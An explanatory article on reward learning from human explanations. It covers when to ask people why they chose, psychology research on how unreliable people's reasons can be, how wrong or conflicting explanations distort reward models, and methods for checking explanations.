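Asking "why?" provides about 2.1 times as much information as the best new comparison, so it is the better use of time if answering takes less than 2.1 times as long. A new comparison is better for quick clips, where comparing takes 4 seconds and explaining takes 20, but an explanation is better when a new comparison means watching two 30-second videos. If the person answers "size", asking "why?" about another such choice would provide only 0.32 bits, less than half as much as the first time. This is one reason to expect explanations to lose value quickly when the same few reasons keep coming up.

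The example also shows that a system needs a separate way to decide when to ask for explanations. Many methods choose pairs to compare on which plausible reward models disagree. All three models here predict the same choice between the large red and small blue boxes, so such a method would not select that pair. Yet an explanation of this choice is worth more than any single comparison of these boxes. A system should ask "why?" when its models predict the same choice for different reasons. Hwang and colleagues leave this kind of selection to future work.

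When people comment on single trajectories, the system has to choose which trajectories to show them. Yang and colleagues' first version chose at random. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method with active learning, in which the system selects its own queries. For example, if a robot moves at a good speed but passes over the pan, almost everyone will comment on the pan. If it also moves too slowly, the system can learn from the comment which fault the person minds more, with roughly the same amount of watching and typing.

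## What happens when the explanations are wrong or inconsistent?

A wrong explanation can do more damage than a wrong judgement, because the system applies it to behaviour the person never saw. In most experiments so far, a program computed the explanations from the true reward, so they were right, but people's explanations can be wrong in several ways. Suppose a passenger prefers one clip of the highway car to another and says "because it changed lanes less".

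- The passenger may be mistaken about what moved them. Perhaps they picked the clip mainly because it was on the right of the screen.
- The explanation may be true but incomplete. Perhaps the car also kept further from a lorry, and that mattered more.
- Explanations may conflict. Another passenger, or the same one a week later, may prefer a car that overtakes quickly.
- The system may misread the words, for example by recording that the passenger liked the car's low speed.

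An explanation is faithful if it gives the real reasons for the person's judgement. A faithful explanation can still mislead the agent if it leaves something out or the system misinterprets it.

### Do people know why they chose?

Doubts about whether people can accurately explain their own choices go back to the "stocking case", an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked.

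People comparing two clips side by side may choose one because of its position. Shuffling the clips removes most of this effect from the choices, since each clip is in the favored position half the time, but it doesn't remove the effect from the explanations. Someone who picks the right-hand clip for its position will still type a reason, such as "smoother", and the reward model then learns about smoothness from a choice that had nothing to do with it.

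In another of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from a novel, some with and some without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the reported emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Both groups may have relied on a general idea of what moves readers, and a language model could supply that kind of explanation without asking anyone.

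People will also explain choices they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, an effect called choice blindness, and some justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had.

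Asking people for reasons can also change their judgement. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. PREDILECT, the system that turns typed reasons into highlighted parts of a clip, collects the reason after the choice, which is probably safer. But someone who has answered the question ten times expects it, and may start to prefer whatever is easiest to justify.

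*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection against the usual reading of the stocking case. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with reasoning about the decision afterwards. This may well be right as philosophy, but it is little help for reward modelling, which requires the causes of a decision.

### Better news about decision weights

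The most relevant recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes. The film choices had consequences, because people later had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. After making their choices, people in both groups reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices and correlated the two sets for each person.

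| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, so the second row is a harder test. Its correlations are still high for homes and moderate for films.

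People might have worked out their weights by looking back at their own choices, or from general ideas about what people want in a home. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The people who had made the choices were more accurate, even though they were not paid for accuracy. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films, five times as much.

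A language model that explains someone else's choice is in much the same position as these observers. It may know more than they did about what people generally want, but it lacks whatever private information gave the choosers their advantage. This changes when the model makes the choice itself. *Worth the Weight* gave language models and 436 people a similar task, with homes that differed in six attributes, and reports that modern models accurately describe how much weight they give each attribute.

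People can know well how much each attribute counted in their choice, yet overlook the effect of where a pair of stockings was placed. I suspect this is mostly because the studies asked different questions. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes that varied and asked how much each one had counted, while Nisbett and Wilson studied an influence that nobody had a reason to consider. If so, a system should ask about listed features where it can, and shuffle the options to deal with things like position rather than rely on people's reports.

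Two findings are reasons for more caution. Individual accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measures Morris and colleagues collected reliably predicted it, including questionnaires on how much insight people think they have. Also, only about 40% of people weighed all the attributes and added the results, as most reward models assume people do. The rest took shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute.

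Rating nine written attributes is also easier than explaining a video, where people first have to turn what they saw into features. Researchers could apply the method to people who train agents by estimating each person's weights from their comparisons and checking those weights against the person's explanations. That would require many more comparisons per person than the 20 that PREDILECT's participants made.

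### A true reason can produce false examples

An honest explanation can still generate false training data. Suppose a person's reward is x₁ + x₂. They prefer option (3, 4), worth 7, to option (2, 1), worth 3, and name x₁ as the reason. This is partly true, since the preferred option has a higher x₁, but x₁ accounts for only 1 point of the 4-point difference and x₂ accounts for the other 3.

A program that varies whatever the person didn't name swaps the two values of x₂. The new options are (3, 1), worth 4, and (2, 4), worth 6. The program keeps the label, so it records that the person prefers (3, 1), which they would reject.

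The same thing happens whenever the program exchanges all the unnamed features and those features together contributed more to the lead than the named ones. Exchanging only some of the unnamed features can produce a false label even when the named features contributed more.

As with the poisonous mushrooms, the model fits the original and swapped pairs best when it gives the unnamed feature, x₂, a weight of zero. Training therefore pushes the model to ignore x₂ in every comparison, even though x₂ influenced the choice most.

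With only two features, people can avoid this by naming the one that contributed more. With several, even the biggest contributor may be smaller than the rest put together. Suppose that all six features of a mushroom matter equally, and that two mushrooms differ by the same amount on every feature. If the person names only features on which their choice was better, exchanging the others in every possible combination gives:

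| Features named | New pairs | Label right | Really a tie | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In this illustration, someone who gives one true reason produces more wrong or meaningless labels than right ones, and a second reason removes most of the wrong ones. The example is unfavourable because people usually care about some features much more than others. Peng and colleagues, whose method uses these exchanges, also ask which option is better on each feature separately, and those answers would raise the neglected weights again. Still, asking "anything else?" looks useful and seems to take little effort.

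### When reasons conflict

In two of the published comments from PREDILECT's corridor study, participants praised the robot for opposite things. One preferred a clip "because of the fast speed", and another liked that the robot "moved at a slower pace". Holk and colleagues had asked participants to imagine being the people in the corridor, and to judge both their own comfort and how well the robot reached its goal. A slow robot is better for comfort and a fast one is better for reaching the goal, so two sensible people could easily disagree.

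Two people who give conflicting comments about a robot's speed may not disagree. Both might want it to go fast in an empty corridor and slow down near people. A reward model can learn this if the value it assigns to speed can depend on the distance to people, but a model with a single weight for speed can only average the two comments. So before treating two explanations as contradictory, a system should check whether they refer to different situations.

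When people really want different things, one option is to learn a separate reward for each person, which requires more feedback from everyone. Another is to keep only the reasons people agree on. Wang and colleagues did this for comments on chatbot responses and discarded more than 90% of the principles they had extracted. This filter removes careless comments, but also any real concern that only one person noticed.

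Conflicting reasons can do harm even when everyone makes the same choice. In the earlier example of the large red toy box and the small blue one, suppose half the people prefer the red box for its size and the other half for its colour. Without explanations, a reward model would correctly predict, with increasing confidence, that people choose the large red box.

ReCouPLe's strict variant penalises any lead outside the stated reason, so it underestimates people's preference for a large red box when some explain their choice by size and others by colour. Each explanation about size pushes the lead on colour towards zero, and each explanation about colour does the same to size. If the two reasons are independent directions in the model and the penalty has a weight of 1, training settles on a lead of 0.22 for each. The model then predicts only a 0.61 probability that people choose the large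 red box, even though everyone did. The loose variant isn't limited in this way, because it leaves room for reward that the explanation doesn't cover and can learn that both features count.

Hwang and colleagues recommend the loose variant when many reasons are plausible, but the evidence is mixed. It was clearly better in their test with misleading background colours. They also judge it slightly better overall in the other experiment with several reasons, but that result depends on which tasks are counted. Its average accuracy was 0.791 against 0.785 on the three training tasks, and 0.750 against 0.755 with the unseen task included. With three training runs, these gaps are too small to count as a difference.

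### What the system makes of the words

Holk and colleagues compared GPT-4's reading of the comments in their corridor study with a human labeller's.

| | Feature | Sentiment | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.71% | 77.14% | 80% |
| False positives | 11.54% | 13.04% | 8% |

The accuracy figures include cases where GPT-4 missed a feature, which does little harm because the system still has the person's choice. False positives, where GPT-4 reported a feature that the person hadn't mentioned, matter more and occurred in 11.54% of cases. When GPT-4 and the labeller agreed on the feature, they disagreed about the sentiment 13.04% of the time and about the magnitude 8% of the time. The three accuracy figures are exactly 30, 27 and 28 out of 35, which suggests a small sample, so the true rates could be quite different.

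The effect of a misreading depends on which parts are wrong. If someone approves of a slow robot, GPT-4 could fill in the form in four ways:

| Reading | Part of the clip highlighted | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, positive, low | The slowest | Raises the reward for going slowly |
| Speed, negative, high | The fastest | Lowers the reward for going fast |
| Speed, positive, high | The fastest | Raises the reward for going fast |
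| Speed, negative, low | The slowest | Lowers the reward for going slowly |

The first row is correct. The second gets both the sentiment and the magnitude wrong, but still teaches the robot to slow down. In one published example, GPT-4 made both mistakes when it read a comment about a slower pace as "speed, negative, high". A reading with only one of these mistakes teaches the opposite of what the person meant. If the two mistakes never occur together, about 21% of the readings with the right feature teach the opposite. If every mistake about magnitude comes with one about sentiment, only 5% do. Holk and colleagues don't report how often the two occur together.

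GPT-4's prompt described the robot's task as well as quoting the comment, and most of its mistaken readings fitted that task. If Holk and colleagues count a reading as correct when either the comment or the task description supports it, the error rate falls to a few per cent. That is reassuring if people want what the developer assumed, but less so for someone with an unusual preference, which the system will tend to replace with the usual one. Holk and colleagues suggest telling the language model to ignore the overall goal when the aim is to learn an individual's taste.

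### How one mistake spreads

ITERS, which turns complaints into penalties, makes 10,000 variants of each marked segment that keep only the features the user gives as the explanation. If a user objects to swerving but marks the car's speed by mistake, the variants have roughly the same speeds but random sideways positions. ITERS labels them all as unwanted, even though the swerving varies at random from one to the next.

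The mistake also affects stored trajectories. Gajcin and colleagues compare them with each new complaint on the named features alone, so a steady drive at a similar speed gains a mark too. The agent then receives a penalty for its speed and keeps swerving. If the user repeats the mistaken complaint, the count goes up and the penalty gets stronger. The published algorithm only raises these counts, so the user cannot withdraw a complaint.

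Making 10,000 variants of every complaint doesn't increase the share of complaints that are wrong. But the variants of a wrong complaint all repeat its mistake, so their errors can't cancel out as 10,000 independent errors might. A wrong complaint does the most harm when there are few complaints. ITERS needed only three marks in the grid task, so one wrong explanation would have spoiled a third of the unwanted examples.

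With many explanations, random mistakes are surprisingly tolerable. Suppose everyone prefers the large red box for its size, but a share ε of people name its colour. After exchanging the unnamed feature, the correct explanations produce the example "large blue beats small red", and the mistaken ones produce the reverse. A reward model that fits these examples gives the large blue box a lead of

$$\ln \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

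The lead is 2.2 when 10% of explanations are wrong and 0.85 when 30% are. It becomes negative only when more than half are wrong. A mistake that most people share, like the ones in the stocking case, would therefore be much worse than frequent but varied mistakes.

The limit is lower if mistaken explanations produce more examples than correct ones. In the mushroom task, suppose careless people name one wrong feature (up to 31 new pairs) and careful people name three right ones (up to 7). If all the pairs bear equally on the same question, the wrong pairs outweigh the right ones once mistaken explanations exceed 7/38 of the total, or about 18%. Dividing each example's weight by the number of examples from the same explanation would bring the limit back to half.

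Experiments could test this arithmetic by corrupting explanations at known rates, but most tests of these methods don't. Holk and colleagues' simulated user made mistakes in 10% of its feedback, but they don't report a separate error rate for its explanations. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reliable explanations, although their simulated user sometimes picked a poor reason. For instance, if the preferred clip led by 2, 1 and −1 on three components, then about 3.5% of the time the simulated user would name the component on which that clip was worse. These errors were a by-product of how it chose reasons, and Hwang and colleagues didn't raise the error rate to see when the method would fail.

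Both Just et al. and Lampinen et al. used wrong explanations, but they made all of them wrong. A designer needs to know what happens when 5%, 20% or 40% are wrong, and whether it matters if the mistakes agree with each other. Testing this with a simulated user would take few resources.

### Trusting explanations less than fully

A system can allow for mistakes in the way that Christiano and colleagues did for choices, when they assumed that one answer in ten was random. If the label on a generated example is wrong with probability ε, the probability that the model assigns to that label becomes

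$$P(\text{label}) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where Δ is the lead of the option that the label favours. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the false label favours (3, 1), which is really 2 points behind. Taken at face value, it gives a correct reward model a loss of 2.1. With ε set to 0.2, the loss is 1.3. The more important change is that the loss can never exceed −ln 0.2, or 1.6, however far behind the favoured option is. When plenty of other evidence contradicts a false example, training can give up on it.

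The closest evidence that weighting explanations by their reliability would work comes from *Masked IRL*. Lightly penalizing the use of features that a language model had marked as irrelevant still worked when some of those labels were wrong, but deleting the features did not. However, *Masked IRL* applied the same light penalty for every explanation. Varying the penalty with each explanation's reliability should work better, if the system can estimate that reliability.

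Asking people how well they explain themselves is unlikely to help, since Morris and colleagues' questionnaires on insight didn't predict accuracy. A person's record may be more useful. If their past explanations predicted their later choices, the system can give their next one more weight. To catch misreadings, the system could have the language model read the same comment several times, with and without the task description, and give the comment less weight when the readings differ.

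### Asking again

Repeating the question can reduce errors in a person's explanations if those errors are independent. For example, if a person gives a wrong reason 20% of the time, taking the majority of three answers about the same choice cuts the error rate to about 10%, at three times the effort. But if they give a wrong reason because it sounds plausible, they will probably give it again.

A better follow-up is to use the explanation to predict a new choice, then offer the person that choice. If someone says they prefer the large red box "because it's bigger", the system can ask them to choose between a large blue box and a small red one. They can answer without knowing anything about their own reasons.

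Suppose the system gives an 80% probability to size being the real reason and 20% to colour. A person who cares about size picks the large blue box with probability 0.88, and a person who cares about colour picks it with probability 0.12. If they pick it, then

$$P(\text{size}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.88}{0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.12} \approx 0.97$$

If they pick the small red box, the probability falls to 0.35, which is a good reason for the system to stop using the explanation. Either way, the comparison also serves as ordinary training data. Each test requires one more judgement, so it makes sense to reserve them for explanations that the system is about to apply to thousands of examples.

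### Showing people what the agent has learned

A system can also explain its learned reward to the person and let them correct it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a car that learns from drives in which the driver always stops for a person walking dogs. Several rewards fit these drives, so the car might learn to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag.

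The tester picks a situation from the training data and asks the car to explain its reward there. The car reports the reward and how strongly each feature affects it. If dogs have little effect, the tester can infer that the car might not stop for a lone dog, even though none appears in the data. The tester rejects the explanation, the car offers one from another reward that also fits the training drives, and the tester says which is closer to what they want. The car updates its reward, and the process repeats until the tester accepts every explanation.

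For rewards that are weighted sums, Mahmud and colleagues show that each comparison of two explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, if the explanations are random. Seven comparisons would therefore remove about 99% of them. However, the analysis assumes that every answer is right. A reward that conflicts with even one answer gets a probability of zero, and no later answer can bring it back. The chance that the true reward survives is:

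| Chance that an answer is wrong | After 7 comparisons | After 64 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 53% |
| 5% | 70% | 4% |
| 10% | 48% | 0.1% |

The experiments with such rewards used 64 comparisons. In practice, people would mostly make mistakes when two explanations are about equally good, and then a reward close to the true one might not be ruled out. The version for neural networks tolerates mistakes better, because it penalises a conflict without ruling the reward out.

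Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated tasks and report no human testers. When the explanations were gradients, which show whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, the agents came close to the best possible score in most tasks. They also tested saliency maps, which show only how much each feature matters. In the dog-walking task, the average penalty was 4.2 without explanations, 2.0 with gradients and 15.6 with saliency maps. The saliency maps showed that dogs were important but not whether the agent should stop for them. The same problem could affect any system in which people mark a feature without a direction, such as a car that is given speed as an important feature but not whether to slow down.

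Choice blindness is also a concern, because people who will defend a choice they never made may approve an explanation they would never have given. Having testers compare two explanations side by side is probably safer than having them approve explanations one at a time, because they have to tell the two apart.

### Testing the explanation before anyone reads it

The agent's natural-language account of its own reward could be wrong too, because unlike a gradient, it isn't computed directly from the reward model. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model for chatbots scores one response above another, and checked its explanations by experiment.

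Suppose the explanation is that the reward model favours step-by-step answers. A second language model adds steps to the lower-scoring response and removes them from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. He et al. then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that had passed both tests. The table gives results for one of three reward models, on 300 pairs of responses not used to train the explainer.

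| Source of the explanations | Passed both tests | Predicted which response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of attributes | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 75% |
| Trained explainer | 48% | 92% |

Even the best explainer's explanations failed at least one test more than half the time, although they nearly always indicated the right response. So an explanation can predict a choice very well without identifying its cause. The editing may have caused some of the failures, since it is hard to add steps to an answer without changing anything else. On the other hand, if an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests by luck.

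He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six features that one reward model seemed to reward without good reason, such as padding, formal wording and a confident tone. They added these features to responses that people had rejected, kept them labelled as rejected, and trained the reward model on the results. Its score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from having more data. The other two reward models also did better with the targeted data than with ordinary data, by 3.1 and 0.4 points.

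This method also changes one feature and keeps the label, but it first tests whether the feature affects the score and filters out edits that might have changed which response is better. GPT-5.5 filtered the candidate habits, and the researchers checked its work. But some users want a formal or confident tone. It would take those users a few minutes to read the list and say which items to remove.
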